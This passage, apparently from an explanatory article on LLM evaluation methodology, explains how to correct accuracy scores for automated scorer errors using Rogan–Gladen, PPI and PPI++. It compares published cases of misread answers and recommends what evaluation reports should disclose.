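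Three mistakes in a sample of 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a true false-positive rate between about 1% and 9%. If only a few per cent of all pairs were similar, most of the pairs GPT-5.4 labelled similar could be false positives. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and randomly varied values of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp).

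Lee and colleagues give the following approximate formula for the variance of the corrected accuracy, where a is the measured accuracy, n is the number of scored replies, and k₁ and k₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong replies in the hand-labelled sample.

`variance = [a(1 − a)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/k₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/k₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²`

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp).

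### How many replies to label

Suppose an evaluator has scored 1,000 of model B's replies and wants a margin of five points either way. The evaluator will label k more replies to similar claims, about 85% of which should be correct. Putting model B's values into the formula gives an equation for k.

`(0.05 / 1.96)² × 0.88² = 0.768 × 0.232 / 1,000 + 0.0794 / k`

`k = 0.0794 / (0.000504 − 0.000178) ≈ 244`

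About 244 labels are enough for a margin of five points, but a margin of three would take more than 24,000, far more than the test contains. The 1,000 scored replies alone leave an uncertainty of almost three points, which labelling does not reduce.

An evaluator who has labelled 244 replies could also ignore the scorer and report the share that the reader marked correct. For model B, that gives a smaller margin, 4.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a smaller margin than this only when the scored set is much larger, and with unlimited scored replies its margin would fall to 4.0 points.

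Lee and colleagues work out when correction can beat hand labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even with unlimited scored replies. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

Corrected scores are still more reliable than raw scores. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, confidence intervals around uncorrected scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

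### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. Here, the predictions are the scorer's marks. PPI subtracts the scorer's mark from the reader's for each labelled reply and adds the average difference to the score.

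`p = measured accuracy + average of (reader's mark − scorer's mark)`

Each reply is marked 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. For every 1,000 of model B's replies, the scorer marks 85 correct answers as wrong and 3 wrong answers as correct. Its marks are therefore too low by an average of 0.082, so the estimated accuracy is 0.768 + 0.082 = 0.85.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the scorer receives.

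`p = labelled accuracy + λ × (measured accuracy − scorer's accuracy on the labelled replies)`

"Labelled accuracy" is the share of labelled replies that the reader marked correct. The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the variance. If the scorer is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies on the hand labels. The table gives approximate margins for model B with 1,000 scored replies and 244 labelled ones.

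| Method | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0 |
| Hand labels alone | 4.5 |
| PPI | 4.4 |
| PPI++, with λ of about 0.5 | 3.3 |

PPI++ is the best choice here, but it requires labelled replies that resemble the scored ones. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI becomes biased if the model's accuracy differs between the two sets. If model B were right on only half of the labelled claims, the average difference would be 0.04, and PPI would estimate 80.8% instead of 85%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 85%, because it uses separate scorer error rates for correct and wrong answers.

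With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can save labelling by measuring Se and Sp once and using them for several models. This works only if the scorer misreads every model's answers at the same rates. Correcting model B's score with the sensitivity measured on model A gives (0.768 − 0.02) / 0.97 = 77.1%, so the corrected ranking is still wrong.

Fiedler found that sharing the values could increase the error. On the biology questions, Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind. Separate values for each model gave a difference of almost zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead. When J is close to zero, no method is a good substitute for a better scorer or more hand labels.

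Fiedler suggests comparing J between models before sharing a correction. A clear difference is a reason not to share one, but sharing can distort the comparison even when no clear difference is found. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and J did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, compared with 4.6 points in the raw scores and 0.9 with PPI++. An evaluator comparing models should therefore label replies from each one.

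Most of these methods also assume that the evaluator chose the labelled sample without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends PPI to rankings in which earlier human judgements influence which pair of models people compare next.

All of these corrections treat the reader's marks as correct. They fix misread answers but not faulty reference labels. If FEVER labels a claim "not enough information" when Wikipedia refutes it, even a perfectly corrected score will count "refuted" as wrong.

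### The cases compared

The table sets out the misreadings described so far. The sizes are in different units because the studies measured different things.

| Case | What the scorer matched | Answers misread | Direction of error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct and chain of thought on HotpotQA | The whole answer | Correct answers in other words | Accuracy too low | 28–29% of sampled rejections were right |
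| AVeriTeC in 2024 | Words shared with the annotators' evidence | Good evidence in other words, and wrong evidence in similar words | Both directions | Correlation of 0.005 with human coverage ratings |
| *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, AVeriTeC claims | The verdict, against rules on the model's other statements | Correct verdicts changed to NEI | Accuracy too low | 6.0 points |
| Jayakumar and Thilak, adversarial split | Scores of two tokens that the model never wrote | "No" read as "yes" | Accuracy and F1 too low | 13.2 points of accuracy, 6.1 of F1 |
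| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen-3 32B on multiple choice | An option letter after a marker | Correct answers that failed exact match | Accuracy too low | 23.8 points |
| XSTest, GPT-4 | Phrases typical of refusals | Helpful replies that contained such phrases | Refusal rate too high | 13.2% instead of 8.4% |
| Kashif and colleagues, prompts about North Koreans | "I can't" with a straight apostrophe | Refusals with a curly apostrophe | Refusal rate too low | 38 refusals found out of 58 |
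| *Pushback in a Haystack* | No string matching tested | Replies that mix correction and affirmation | Rejected claims could count as supported | 29.4% of replies at risk, error not measured |

In the cases where accuracy was measured, misreading answers mostly lowered the score. This is expected, since strict rules miss correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. The pattern may also arise because wrong answers marked correct are harder to catch.

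The rules in the Ostrava study changed verdicts that the software had read correctly. This has the same effect on accuracy as misreading an answer, and the effect also differed between models.

### What to report

A report should state its exact rule for extracting answers, preferably by publishing the code. One line in each of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak compared would have shown whether the two-token fault affected that paper. If answers are read from probabilities, the report should name the tokens and the prompt template.

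An evaluation report should give the number of correct, wrong, refused and unparsed replies for each model, and explain how each group is counted in the accuracy score. Refusals and formatting failures need separate counts because they have different causes and remedies. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, report instruction following alongside accuracy. Phi-3-mini scored 96.6% on instruction following and 35.8% on accuracy, so a model can follow the format very well and still give wrong answers.

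If people checked a sample, the report should say how they chose it, how many replies they read from each model, and what Se and Sp they found. Fiedler also recommends reporting J for each model, the difference in J between models, and whether the published accuracy is raw or corrected. If the report gives a confidence interval, it should say what uncertainty the interval covers, because an interval based only on the number of claims leaves out the scorer's mistakes.

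A comparison of two systems on the same claims should report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* explains why the totals are not enough. If only ten answers change, at least nine must change in the same direction for the difference to be statistically significant, and if twenty change, at least fifteen must. The same counts are useful when an evaluator changes the extraction rule and rescores old replies.

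For model B, a short statement could read: "Prefix match marked 768 of 1,000 replies correct. We counted the 20 unparsed replies as wrong. A reader checked 244 further replies chosen at random and found a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected accuracy is 85%, plus or minus 5 points." Publishing the individual replies with their marks would let others check the reader's decisions and apply a different rule.
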